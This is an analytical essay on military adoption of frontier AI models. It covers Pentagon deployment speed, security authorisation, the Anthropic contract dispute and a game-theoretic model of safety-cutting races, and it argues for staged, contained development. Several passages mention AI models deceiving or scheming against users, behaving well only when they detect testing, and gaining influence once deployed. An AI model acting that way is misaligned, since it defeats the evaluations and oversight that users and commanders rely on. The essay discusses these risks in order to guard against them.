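# Military Use of Advanced AI and the Pressure to Deploy It Quickly: The Case for Staged, Contained Development

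## What is proposed, and the terms it uses

Armed forces have used specialised AI for years, mostly to sort images and data. More recently, the United States has also put general-purpose models, the kind behind commercial chatbots, on its classified networks. Staged, contained development is a proposal for what to do until people understand how the newest of these models behave. Developers would build and test the most capable systems in isolation, armed forces would receive only narrow capabilities drawn from them, and use would expand in stages as evidence accumulates.

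The Pentagon, which signs its documents as the Department of War (2026), aims to deploy new general AI models within 30 days of their public release. At release, a company may have tested its model for only some weeks, and outside users will have just begun to use it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a later presidential memorandum combines rapid adoption of the most advanced models with a requirement that fielded systems be steerable and controllable. The proposal is based on doubt that anyone can meet both demands within 30 days.

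### Frontier models and alignment

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change over time. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that the industry's leader changes every month and maybe every week, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

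The proposal is concerned more with how general a system is than with how it ranks against others. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems that plan, reason and coordinate across broad cognitive work from narrow applications such as image recognition. They say the boundary is blurring as general systems take over specialised functions. A logistics officer can ask the model that drafts her supply tables to write software or guess at an adversary's intentions, and it will produce an answer whether or not anyone planned or tested for that use.

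Official American terms do little to distinguish these systems. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Superintelligence Office without changing its mission, according to UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*. Technologists usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that surpass human intelligence overall.

Alignment is how far a system's behaviour, in and out of tests, follows what its developers and legitimate users intend. Behaviour outside tests is hard to predict. For a narrow system, such as one that finds vehicles in satellite images, testers can collect pictures resembling those of the mission and count the errors. The count is a fair forecast as long as the mission's pictures still resemble the test pictures. Nobody can draw up an equivalent set of test situations for a general system. Even its abilities are hard to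 determine. Pruet and colleagues point out that many tasks a model fails with little reasoning effort become achievable once it has enough computing power to think the problem through. A test that gives the model little computing power can therefore miss abilities that users will later be able to draw on.

A model may also behave well because it can tell that it is being tested. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that researchers have already shown general-purpose systems lying to and scheming against their own users. Good conduct during a test is weak evidence that a model is not deceptive, since an aligned model and a deceptive one would both behave well.

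The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) criticizes studies in which off-the-shelf language models escalated simulated crises, often to nuclear use. In its own counter-study, telling the model to be cautious, or to consider de-escalation, significantly reduced the escalation. This is a fair criticism of the alarming studies, but it is equally a reason to distrust reassuring ones, because a few words in the prompt were enough to change the result.

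### Internal deployment, public release and fielding

Deployment means putting a system to real use, and a frontier model is usually deployed more than once. Internal deployment tends to come first. The developer's own staff use the model, perhaps to write code or run experiments. This use is easy to overlook because no customer is involved, but a model with access to its developer's code and computers can already do damage. In a public release, the company opens the model to outsiders, who soon try things the testers did not. Fielding is deployment to military or intelligence users for actual missions.

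A government might receive a model before the public does, and it would then not know what public use would have revealed. A model withheld from both the public and the military is still not contained if it runs freely inside the company that built it.

### How a commercial model reaches a military user

The path starts with a contract. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, reported that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to bring frontier AI onto its classified networks. Disagreement over contract terms can end the process. Anthropic, which The Cipher Brief describes as the first AI company to deploy frontier models on classified government networks, lost its place after it refused to waive restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.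 Signing a contract also does not immediately produce a working system. When the eight agreements were new, Obis (2026), in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, reported that it was unclear when the models would become available.

Security authorisation follows, and this is usually where the time goes. Under federal law a senior official must accept the cybersecurity risk of a system and issue an "authorisation to operate". Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains why that is slow:

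- The official approves a combination of software, people and procedures for one specific mission. The same software in a different mission needs a separate approval.
- The government's catalogue holds more than 1,000 security requirements, and several hundred apply to most military and intelligence systems. Officials differ over which ones they care about and rarely write it down.
- A system that handles the most closely held intelligence data needs a further authorisation from the intelligence side.
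- No accessible directory of authorising officials exists. A programme has to find one with the right remit and some free capacity, and at least one Pentagon innovation programme met a backlog of more than a year.

Carroll looked for official data on how long authorisation takes and found none. One cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects recorded timelines of up to 36 months, and FedTech (2025) cites a working group's estimate of six months to three years for a first authorisation. Neither figure is official or specific to AI models. One short cut is to design software for a platform that already holds an authorisation, since the software can then inherit more than 80 per cent of its required controls. The Pentagon's chief information officer says an overhaul of the whole process is under way, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*.

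More than half of the surveyed projects lost time to credentials and portal access, from which nobody learned anything about the software, so this delay should not be read as caution about AI. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believes that civilians died because known fixes were awaiting approval. The authorising official answers for data breaches, so a model can meet all of that official's requirements while its alignment remains unknown.

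Evidence about how a system behaves has to come from test and evaluation, which checks whether the system does its job under mission conditions. This step is the least settled one for general models. The Pentagon lacks standardised, enforceable AI safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. Good testing is slow, with better reason than authorisation, because people have to build realistic scenarios, run them with real operators, and repeat the work when the model changes. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) wants the Pentagon to modernise its testing and warns against gutting it. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, expects trust to determine how widely soldiers use these systems.

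Using a classified network adds delays. A supplier needs approved facilities, computing hardware and accounts inside the network, because it cannot serve the model over the internet from its own data centre. It also needs a way to maintain a product whose users' data it may not be allowed to see. The Pentagon grades hosting environments by "Impact Level". Level 5 is the highest for sensitive but unclassified data, and the eight agreements of May 2026 cover levels 6 and 7, which are classified. The process for getting onto these networks is still unclear enough that Michael ordered a study of it on 27 October 2026, with up to 12 months to report, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

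The last step is for people to use the system. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), but having an account may not mean getting much use from it. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with a commercial model at home, because the portal offered no way to connect a model to other software or to an inbox. An analysis in War on the Rocks treats this step as decisive, on the view that competition depends more on how broadly a military integrates a capability than on who fields the most advanced system first.

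ChatGPT, offered as an office tool, took nearly seven months to reach GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal that already hosted Google's Gemini. OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to add it in early February 2026. In June the company expected a debut in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley (2026) in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*. It appeared on 31 August, after what Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, describes as months of security testing. Its level 5 clearance did not allow it to handle classified information, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

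Classified work proceeded separately. By 10 September, according to Michael, users of Maven, the military's intelligence and targeting platform, had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and the rival model Grok, and about 90 per cent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, roughly six months after the order to remove them. Updating a model already on a network may well be faster than installing one for the first time or changing supplier, but a month is still short compared with anything in this record.

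### Staging, containment and narrowness

The proposal combines three restrictions. Staging controls when users get a system or more authority for it. Containment limits who and what can reach the system while developers build and test it, and what the system can reach. Narrowness limits what users get to a bounded function, without a general system's other capabilities. A cautious programme might well adopt all three, which is probably why people treat them as one, but each can exist without the others.

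The Council on Foreign Relations piece recommends staging, but not isolated development or bounded functions. It calls for independent vetting and phased deployments so that evaluation can continue throughout. ChatGPT on GenAI.mil is also loosely staged, since users got chat and file handling first, with other features to follow. It seems to lack a stage gate, a decision point at which stated evidence is required before a system gets wider use or more authority. Without such a gate, scheduled releases will go ahead whatever the evidence shows.

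A company would be using containment alone if it trained and tested a model on machines with no outside connection, gave only a few vetted staff access, and then sold the entire model to every customer on the same day. The isolation would protect the world during development but end at release. A classified network is meant to keep outsiders away from a ministry's secrets, which can look like containment, but a general model running inside it can still reach whatever data and tools its users connect.

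The Army's chatbot for recruiters, "Staff Sgt. Star", is an everyday example of a narrow tool. It answers questions about waivers and procedures from a curated set of approved material, and the Army developed it in less than three months, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. A tool like that doesn't need an isolated laboratory or a sequence of gates. But restricting the inputs does not fully restrict the outputs. In the same article, a Broadcom security executive imagines a system that combines maintenance, supply and deployment records, each properly protected, into an assessment of which units are vulnerable, information that no single document contained.

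Contractual limits on use are different because the customer still holds a general system and promises not to do certain things with it. OpenAI's Pentagon contracts, for example, rule out directing autonomous weapons, mass domestic surveillance and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

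Two of the restrictions can also be combined without the third. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, the Pentagon in October 2026 ordered a pilot of a limited tool for classifying documents, due within 180 days. The tool will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions only if the pilot meets its goals. The pilot combines a bounded function with something close to a stage gate, but the order does not depend on isolated development.

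### The case as eight premises

The argument's conclusion is that developers should build and test the most capable systems in isolation, that armed forces should meanwhile receive only narrow capabilities, and that wider use should wait for evidence at each stage. The full conclusion depends on all eight premises below. Most are matters of degree, and some trade off against others. For example, the more useful narrow capabilities prove, the less armed forces lose by waiting for the general system. If isolation proved impractical, staging might still be worthwhile on its own.

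1. **Rivalry creates deployment pressure.** States that fear falling behind have reasons to put AI systems to use earlier than the systems' readiness alone would justify.
2. **Governments can act on that pressure.** They have enough money, contracts and legal power to make developers supply models on the government's timetable.
3. **Early fielding of general systems risks severe failure.** The possible harm is large enough, and likely enough, to outweigh what some months of earlier use would bring.
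4. **Developers can isolate their work well enough.** Isolation need not be perfect, but it has to hold both against thieves trying to get in and against the system's own actions.
5. **Narrow capabilities give enough military value.** Bounded functions meet enough of what armed forces actually need that commanders and ministers will accept them for the time being.
6. **Evidence can show when to widen use.** Tests and experience can separate a system that is ready for the next stage from one that only looks ready.
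7. **The delay is affordable.** A state that waits does not lose so much ground to its rivals that waiting does more harm than the failures it avoids.
8. **Isolation does not provoke something worse.** Rivals, allies and citizens who learn of a powerful project behind closed doors do not respond with sabotage, a faster race or a loss of trust that costs more than the isolation saves.

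## Why military rivalry pushes states to deploy early

The first premise is that rivalry between states creates deployment pressure, meaning incentives or orders that lead an actor to deploy a system earlier than it would if it considered only the system's readiness. How quickly an actor deploys doesn't by itself show whether it is under such pressure. A ministry that fields a translation tool within two weeks, after the tool has passed every test the ministry cares about, is not under pressure in this sense. Another ministry might take seven months and still be under considerable pressure, if its testers had asked for a year and most of the seven months were spent on account credentials.

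A state that deploys early under pressure may be making the right choice. An army under attack, for example, may knowingly accept a less tested system because more people would die while it waited. The premise is only that rivalry leads states to deploy sooner than they otherwise would.

### Where the pressure comes from

Several motives can lead states to deploy military AI early, and a policy that addresses one may leave the others in place. The most obvious motive is an expected first-mover advantage. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz's argument that AI could shift the military balance towards first movers and towards states able to integrate it at scale. These two sources of advantage call for different policies, because a state that expects to gain mainly from integration has reason to invest in training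 and infrastructure but much less reason to field a new model a few months sooner.

A state can also deploy early because it fears what a rival would do with an advantage, even if it doesn't want one itself. One such fear is that AI might let a rival destroy a country's nuclear missiles and submarines before that country could retaliate. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, discusses this fear at length. One contributor, James Fearon, thinks such a strike would stay unreliable even with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. The defender can use decoys, move its forces at random and cut its networks off from the outside, and the attacker can never rehearse the actual strike.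 But leaders act on what they believe, as another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out, so a government can fear a strike that is technically impossible. Mueller is writing about preventive attacks, but the same fear also gives a government reason to field its own systems early.

Uncertainty about the rival's progress strengthens both motives. A government that cannot tell whether its rival is six months behind or one month ahead may well plan for the worse case.

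Each month of delay does more harm when a state is at war. According to Kempkey and colleagues, the war in Ukraine has cut development cycles from years to months, and a Ukrainian system called Avengers scans drone footage and flags roughly 12,000 Russian targets a week. This is good evidence that war speeds up deployment, but much weaker evidence that armies at war will accept general systems that nobody understands, because Avengers is a narrow system.

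Finally, people within a country may have their own reasons for speed and present them as security concerns. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He thinks the belief survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" in a submission on AI policy. Abiri's subject is regulation, but a company that wants its model on a military network sooner could use the same argument, and may sincerely believe it. If the rival fell far behind, fear of it should fade while the commercial interest in a quick sale would remain, which is one way to tell the two motives apart.

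### The security dilemma

In 1978, the international relations scholar Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma, in which steps a state takes for its own safety can make other states less safe, even when nobody intends harm. The other states cannot tell whether a new capability is defensive, so they assume the worst and build up their own. The first state then takes this as confirmation of its suspicions.

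Suppose one country puts a general-purpose model on its classified network to plan supply routes. A rival learns of the contract from the press. The rival cannot see what officers ask the model to do, and the same model could also help plan an invasion. It therefore shortens its tests and deploys its own model earlier than planned. The first country notices that its rival is hurrying and shortens its own tests in response.

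In her contribution to the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps explains why AI makes military rivalry worse. Progress is hidden in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, so rivals can't count it as they would missiles. Companies lead much of the work on their own timetables, so a rival may mistake a commercial decision for state policy.

Kreps concludes from this that the greatest danger lies in a long, murky period before AGI arrives, and that faster development could be safer if rivals could track each other's test results and scale of training. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger because competitors cut corners. He observes that external testing before an AI release now takes a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He also notes that the published policies of OpenAI,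 Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did.

Brundage concedes that better testing methods explain some of the shortening. His is still the most direct evidence that competition shortens tests, although it comes from companies competing for customers, not from defence ministries. It also poses a problem for Kreps, whose remedy requires openness as well as speed. She acknowledges that a state may lose out if it is open while its rival is secretive, and the harder the two compete, the more each stands to gain from secrecy.

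### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the logic of corner-cutting into a small game-theoretic model. Their players are teams competing to build the first powerful AI, but the structure carries over, with some strain, to states competing to field one. It has these parts:

- **Capability, c.** How good a team is at building AI.
- **Safety level, s.** How many precautions the team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Each team chooses its own.
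- **Score, c − s.** The team with the highest score builds its AI first and wins.
- **Disaster probability, 1 − s.** The winner's system succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- **Enmity, e.** How much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 to 1. Its own success is worth 1 to a team, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

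Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses a safety level s, which is also its probability of success. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), because the leader's success is worth 1 − e to it. To overtake the leader, the follower must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. That is also its chance of success, so it can expect almost s − Δ.

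The follower gains by overtaking the leader if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. If the leader's safety level is above Δ/e, the follower therefore has reason to undercut it. The leader must then cut its own safety to stay in front, and both keep cutting until the leader reaches s = Δ/e. A leader whose advantage Δ is at least as large as e can maintain complete safety without being overtaken.

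With a lead of Δ = 0.2 and enmity of e = 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most s = 0.2 without being overtaken, and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the limit rises to s = 0.5, which still leaves a 50 per cent risk. If the leader chose s = 0.7, the follower could expect 0.42 from losing and almost 0.5 from overtaking, so it would overtake. At s = 0.5 both options are worth 0.3, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking.

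These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured the lead between the United States and China in the model's units, which are not months. The model's score is capability minus safety, so a lead of 0.2 means that the leader's extra skill is worth a fifth of what a team would gain by dropping every precaution. The direction of the effect still applies to both countries. A smaller lead or greater hostility leaves less room for care, even for a leader who would much prefer to be careful.

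The model's best-known result is about information. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a ceiling, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. They then compare teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | High enmity (e = 1, μ = 2) | Lower enmity (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
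|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, teams are safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When enmity and μ are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own, as the right-hand column and the body of the paper show. The abstract's claim that danger increases the more teams know is therefore too strong. The left-hand pattern arises because a leading team cuts corners when it sees a close rival, and close rivals are common. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, but it then wins only if every other team is even weaker.

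This seems to contradict Kreps, who sees uncertainty as the problem. The disagreement is partly about which harm is at issue, since Kreps describes a war that starts from a misreading and the model describes a disaster that the winner causes. The model also assumes that teams without information weigh all the possibilities evenly, whereas states in Jervis's security dilemma assume the worst, so an uninformed government may act as though it had almost no lead. Whether secrecy calms or worsens a race depends on which description fits real governments better, and Jervis's seems more realistic for rivals that already distrust each other.

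The model also leaves out several things that matter for military use. It assumes a single race with one winner and no way to withdraw a system that misbehaves. Each team in the model sets its own safety level, whereas a government that orders an AI system from a company may set the deadline without knowing what the company's testers know. The model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, but a real failure might cripple one army and help its enemy. A rival that expected to benefit in this way would have less reason to overtake, so the model may exaggerate the pressure in such cases. Finally, the model treats precautions only as a source of delay, although a safer system might well fight better.

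### What a longer lead buys

If a larger lead leaves more room for safety, a country worried about safety might conclude that it should race harder. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead and then use part of it to work on alignment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reject this in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, and argue that racing towards AI far beyond human ability carries three dangers.

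A country that races to develop advanced AI may lose the race. It may also set off a war, because AI power is hard to measure and each side may overestimate its own chances or fear that the balance will soon shift permanently. Such a war is not certain, since the leading powers both have nuclear weapons and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The third danger is that nobody controls the result. Building a powerful system without regard for safety is quicker than building a safe one, so a race takes time and resources away from alignment. It also promotes secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety research. If many actors can go ahead, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone.

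Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and would then choose to use its lead to improve safety. They see little sign that the current administration would make that choice. The race model also suggests that a longer lead helps only if pursuing it does not raise hostility enough to cancel the benefit. If a country doubles its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but alarms its rival, so that enmity rises from 0.4 to 1, the safety level the country can maintain falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

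The third danger is about hypothetical systems, and most of it does not apply to the models that armed forces use now. The part about time does apply, because a rival's announcement can lead a state to cut a week of testing whether or not the model is superintelligent.

### Whether there is a race at all

Some scholars think "race" is the wrong word for military competition over AI. Kempkey and colleagues report that Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, argued in 2021 that AI is a diffuse general-purpose technology rather than a countable weapon, and that military spending on it was growing far more slowly than spending does in real arms races. He thought the situation looked more like an ordinary security dilemma. His point about spending may be out of date. His other points do little to weaken the premise that rivalry pushes states to deploy early, because a security dilemma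 is enough to make them hurry.

The more serious criticism is that talk of a race causes one. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously speak or act, at least in public, as though it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see nothing like the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if the United States were racing. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. Rendall and colleagues worry that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

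Official statements about AI create a security dilemma, much as weapons buildups do. American officials say that whoever wins in AI wins everything, Chinese officials conclude that they must not lose, and American officials then treat China's response as evidence for their original claim.

Heated talk could plausibly push states to deploy early, but this is hard to test because such talk and real rivalry tend to occur together. A government's public statements are also poor evidence in a field where the main difficulty is that neither side can see what the other is doing. A country could have no interest in superintelligence and still be fielding military AI as fast as it can. Kempkey and colleagues describe China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as already sharing battlefield lessons and developing systems together.

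If the critics are right, the first premise still holds, but in a changed form. The pressure is real once officials believe in the race, but they can partly control it by changing what they say and signal. In the model, talk of a race raises enmity without increasing the lead. A government that staged its own deployments while proclaiming a contest for dominance would undermine its own policy by adding to the pressure to deploy early.

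In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) describe a second way that talk of a race with China can defeat its purpose. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and argue that suppliers and some safety organisations use the supposed race to lower the standards for military systems. They argue that the resulting unreliable systems could leave the United States weaker against China.

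One historical comparison is with Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the wartime atomic bomb project who later founded the formal analysis of technological risk. Starr worked during an arms race and supported the use of the bomb on Japan, yet he asked how safe was safe enough. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in daily life. His example shows that rivalry does not automatically make people abandon safety standards. The comparison is limited because his number was for power stations, and a country can wait for electricity more easily than for a weapon it thinks its enemy has.

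### Whether armies would rather wait

Kempkey and colleagues examine deployment pressure in conflicts other than war between great powers, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states. They describe how such conflicts could lead to a loss of control over AI. War brings time pressure and scarcity, while aligning an AI system takes time and money and may reduce its speed or autonomy. Leaders who fear defeat more than misalignment therefore put less aligned systems into command, logistics and intelligence, where a misaligned system could gain information and influence.

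The paper presents this path as its most speculative part and gives no numerical estimates for it. The body calls the path "plausible and likely", while the summary calls it "plausible but highly conditional", which is closer to what the paper shows. The path requires smaller states and armed groups to obtain very capable systems. It also requires alignment to take substantial resources, which it might not. The paper leaves open whether these wars would add much to the pressure that competition in AI creates anyway.

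Their most important doubt is whether war makes armies hasty at all. A system that fails in battle can get people killed, lose territory and end careers, so commanders may prefer something slower that they can trust. The race model can represent this if we suppose that careful engineering also makes a system work better, so that each unit of safety lowers the score by only half a unit. The leader with Δ = 0.2 and e = 1 could then maintain a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. If safety did not lower the score at all, the race to cut corners would stop. Armstrong and colleagues did not calculate this case, but it follows from their set-up and shows that the pressure to cut corners depends heavily on whether precautions reduce performance.

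However, the people who prefer reliability are those who will suffer from the errors, and they often do not set the schedule. Khlaaf and Myers West blame technologists, who in their account decide how much risk is acceptable while military personnel and civilians live with the consequences. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should only measure the risk, and elected officials and regulators should decide how much of it to accept.

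Like technologists, the Pentagon is in a hurry, and it set the 30-day target for new models itself. The gap that Khlaaf and Myers West describe exists whichever office sets the date, because a minister who wants to announce a new system and a supplier who wants to sell one are both far from the unit that will use it.

Soldiers can partly protect themselves against this by not using a bad tool. That works when the failures are frequent and visible, as when a model keeps sending trucks to the wrong depot. It works much less well when a model gives sound advice for months and then fails in its first real crisis, because by then its users have good reason to trust it.

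## How a government can make rapid deployment happen

The second premise is that a government has enough money, contracts and legal power to make developers supply models on its timetable. In 2026 the United States publicly tried or threatened most of the ways to do this. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth set out several on 9 January in the Department of War's AI strategy memo. President Trump added others on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also covers the intelligence agencies and every other agency with a national security role.

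Both men justify speed by pointing to rivals. Hegseth calls military AI a race for the foreseeable future, and Trump writes that competitors use AI and autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. Neither names a Chinese or Russian system or says when one reached its users. Trump's memorandum also orders the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign uses of AI, so the government apparently wants to know more than it does. Ukraine's wartime use of Avengers, a narrow system, does not show whether China's armed forces field general models faster than American forces do.

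### Buying criteria

A buyer can influence suppliers by announcing in advance what it will pay for. Hegseth made the Pentagon's 30-day target for deploying new models a primary criterion for buying them, and he ordered the department's AI office to agree on a delivery schedule with vendors. A company that cannot meet the target is at a disadvantage, even if its model is better.

The 30 days begin at public release, so the company chooses when they begin. It could test a model in isolation for another two months before release and still meet the target. The target mainly limits the time after release for the government to do its own testing and adapt the model to military networks.

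Hegseth set one other primary criterion, "model objectivity", by which he means answers free of ideological tuning. He gave the AI office 90 days to write benchmarks for it. He set no equivalent criterion for reliability or for how well users can control a model.

The department also rewards speed through its internal funding. The AI office ranks projects by speed and impact and reports monthly to Hegseth's deputy. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for their missions, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. An officer who doubts that a model is ready therefore has a reason to adopt it anyway. Usage is also a poor measure of readiness, since people may use an unreliable tool heavily until its first serious failure.

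A defence secretary can set such criteria by memo, and a successor can revoke them the same way. How much they influence a supplier depends on how much it wants the business. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company was valued at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon's own purchases give it little leverage over a company of that size, although its influence over other customers may matter more.

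It is hard to check whether the Pentagon meets its 30-day target, because reports usually name a product such as ChatGPT and leave out the version of the model behind it. The available dates run from contracts and orders, not from public release:

| What happened | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's target for a new model | Public release | Available to users | 30 days |
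| ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models | Agreement, early February 2026 | 31 August 2026 | Nearly 7 months |
| Classified work moved off Anthropic's models | Removal order, early March 2026 | About 90 per cent complete on 10 September | About 6 months |
| Users of Maven, the targeting platform, tried newer versions of ChatGPT | Agreements with eight companies, May 2026 | By 10 September | A little over 4 months at most |

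The seven-month figure for ChatGPT may overstate the model's delay, since the portal could have received a much newer version than the one on sale in February. The classified figures may also overstate the delay, because Vincent reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that the work on Maven had moved "months ago". GenAI.mil also falls short of Hegseth's January order. It has almost 1.7 million users, and he wanted it to serve three million people at all classification levels.

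Each new model also requires a new round of testing. The California court's order describes how this worked for Claude, Anthropic's model. The company could not patch a delivered model like ordinary software, so each new version replaced the old one completely. Before approving a version, cloud providers and the Pentagon tested its security and ran their own evaluations. They gave it prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with earlier baselines and human answers. These checks resemble a stage gate, but the 30-day target sets a date for testers to finish, however many problems they find.

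Most of the recorded delay comes from contracts, security testing and the change of suppliers. No source describes an official holding back a model because nobody yet understood its behaviour.

### Contract terms

Contract terms determine who decides what a model may do after delivery. Hegseth gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Under such a clause, the law is the only limit on use, and the supplier cannot add its own.

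A model may not be ready for every lawful use. An officer may lawfully ask a model to predict where an enemy will attack, even if its predictions were no better than chance in the developer's tests. One way for a supplier to act on such results is to restrict that use in its usage policy.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov. Anthropic's policy for that version was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the Pentagon's users asked.

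In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on the basis of the company's training and tests that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, he thought Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible.

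The Pentagon's answer was about authority. Hegseth told Amodei in February 2026 that his concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Michael said that Anthropic had wanted officials to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. If he was right, this would be a serious defect in wartime, when an operation might depend on whether someone at the company answered the phone. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy, and Michael himself traced the complaint to an offer to permit exceptions.

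Anthropic's two bans are contractual limits, not staged development, but the ban on autonomous warfare follows the same reasoning as a stage gate. The company had looked for evidence that its model was reliable in that use and had not found it. Under a contract that permits any lawful use, the supplier cannot insist on such evidence, and the decision is left to a customer who may know less about the model.

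Trump's memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable or degrade a system on which soldiers depend, or materially change it without the government's approval. This keeps a supplier from switching off a planning system during a battle because of a payment dispute. However, the rule also removes a safeguard. If a developer discovers after delivery that its model deceives users in rare situations, it can warn the government but cannot withdraw the model on its own. The government then needs staff who can judge the warning quickly.

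A government can impose its terms more easily when it has several suppliers and systems with replaceable parts, because it loses much less if one company refuses. The agreements of May 2026, which the White House credits with placing advanced AI directly in soldiers' hands, gave the Pentagon eight suppliers. Michael had called it a mistake to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic, because that supplier might fall behind. Hegseth's January memo also told programme managers to design systems so that they could replace components at the speed of the commercial market.

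OpenAI, one of the eight, complicates this account. In July it published the exclusions in its Pentagon contracts, Broadband Breakfast reported, and those on surveillance and autonomous weapons sound close to what Anthropic had asked for. In an internal message quoted by the California court, Amodei called the protections in OpenAI's deal "safety theater," though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor. If OpenAI's exclusions bind the Pentagon, the Pentagon can accept such limits and may have objected mainly to how Anthropic pressed for them. If the exclusions only restate existing law, they add nothing to an "any lawful use" clause. OpenAI's published summary is too short to show which is true.

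### Waiving internal rules

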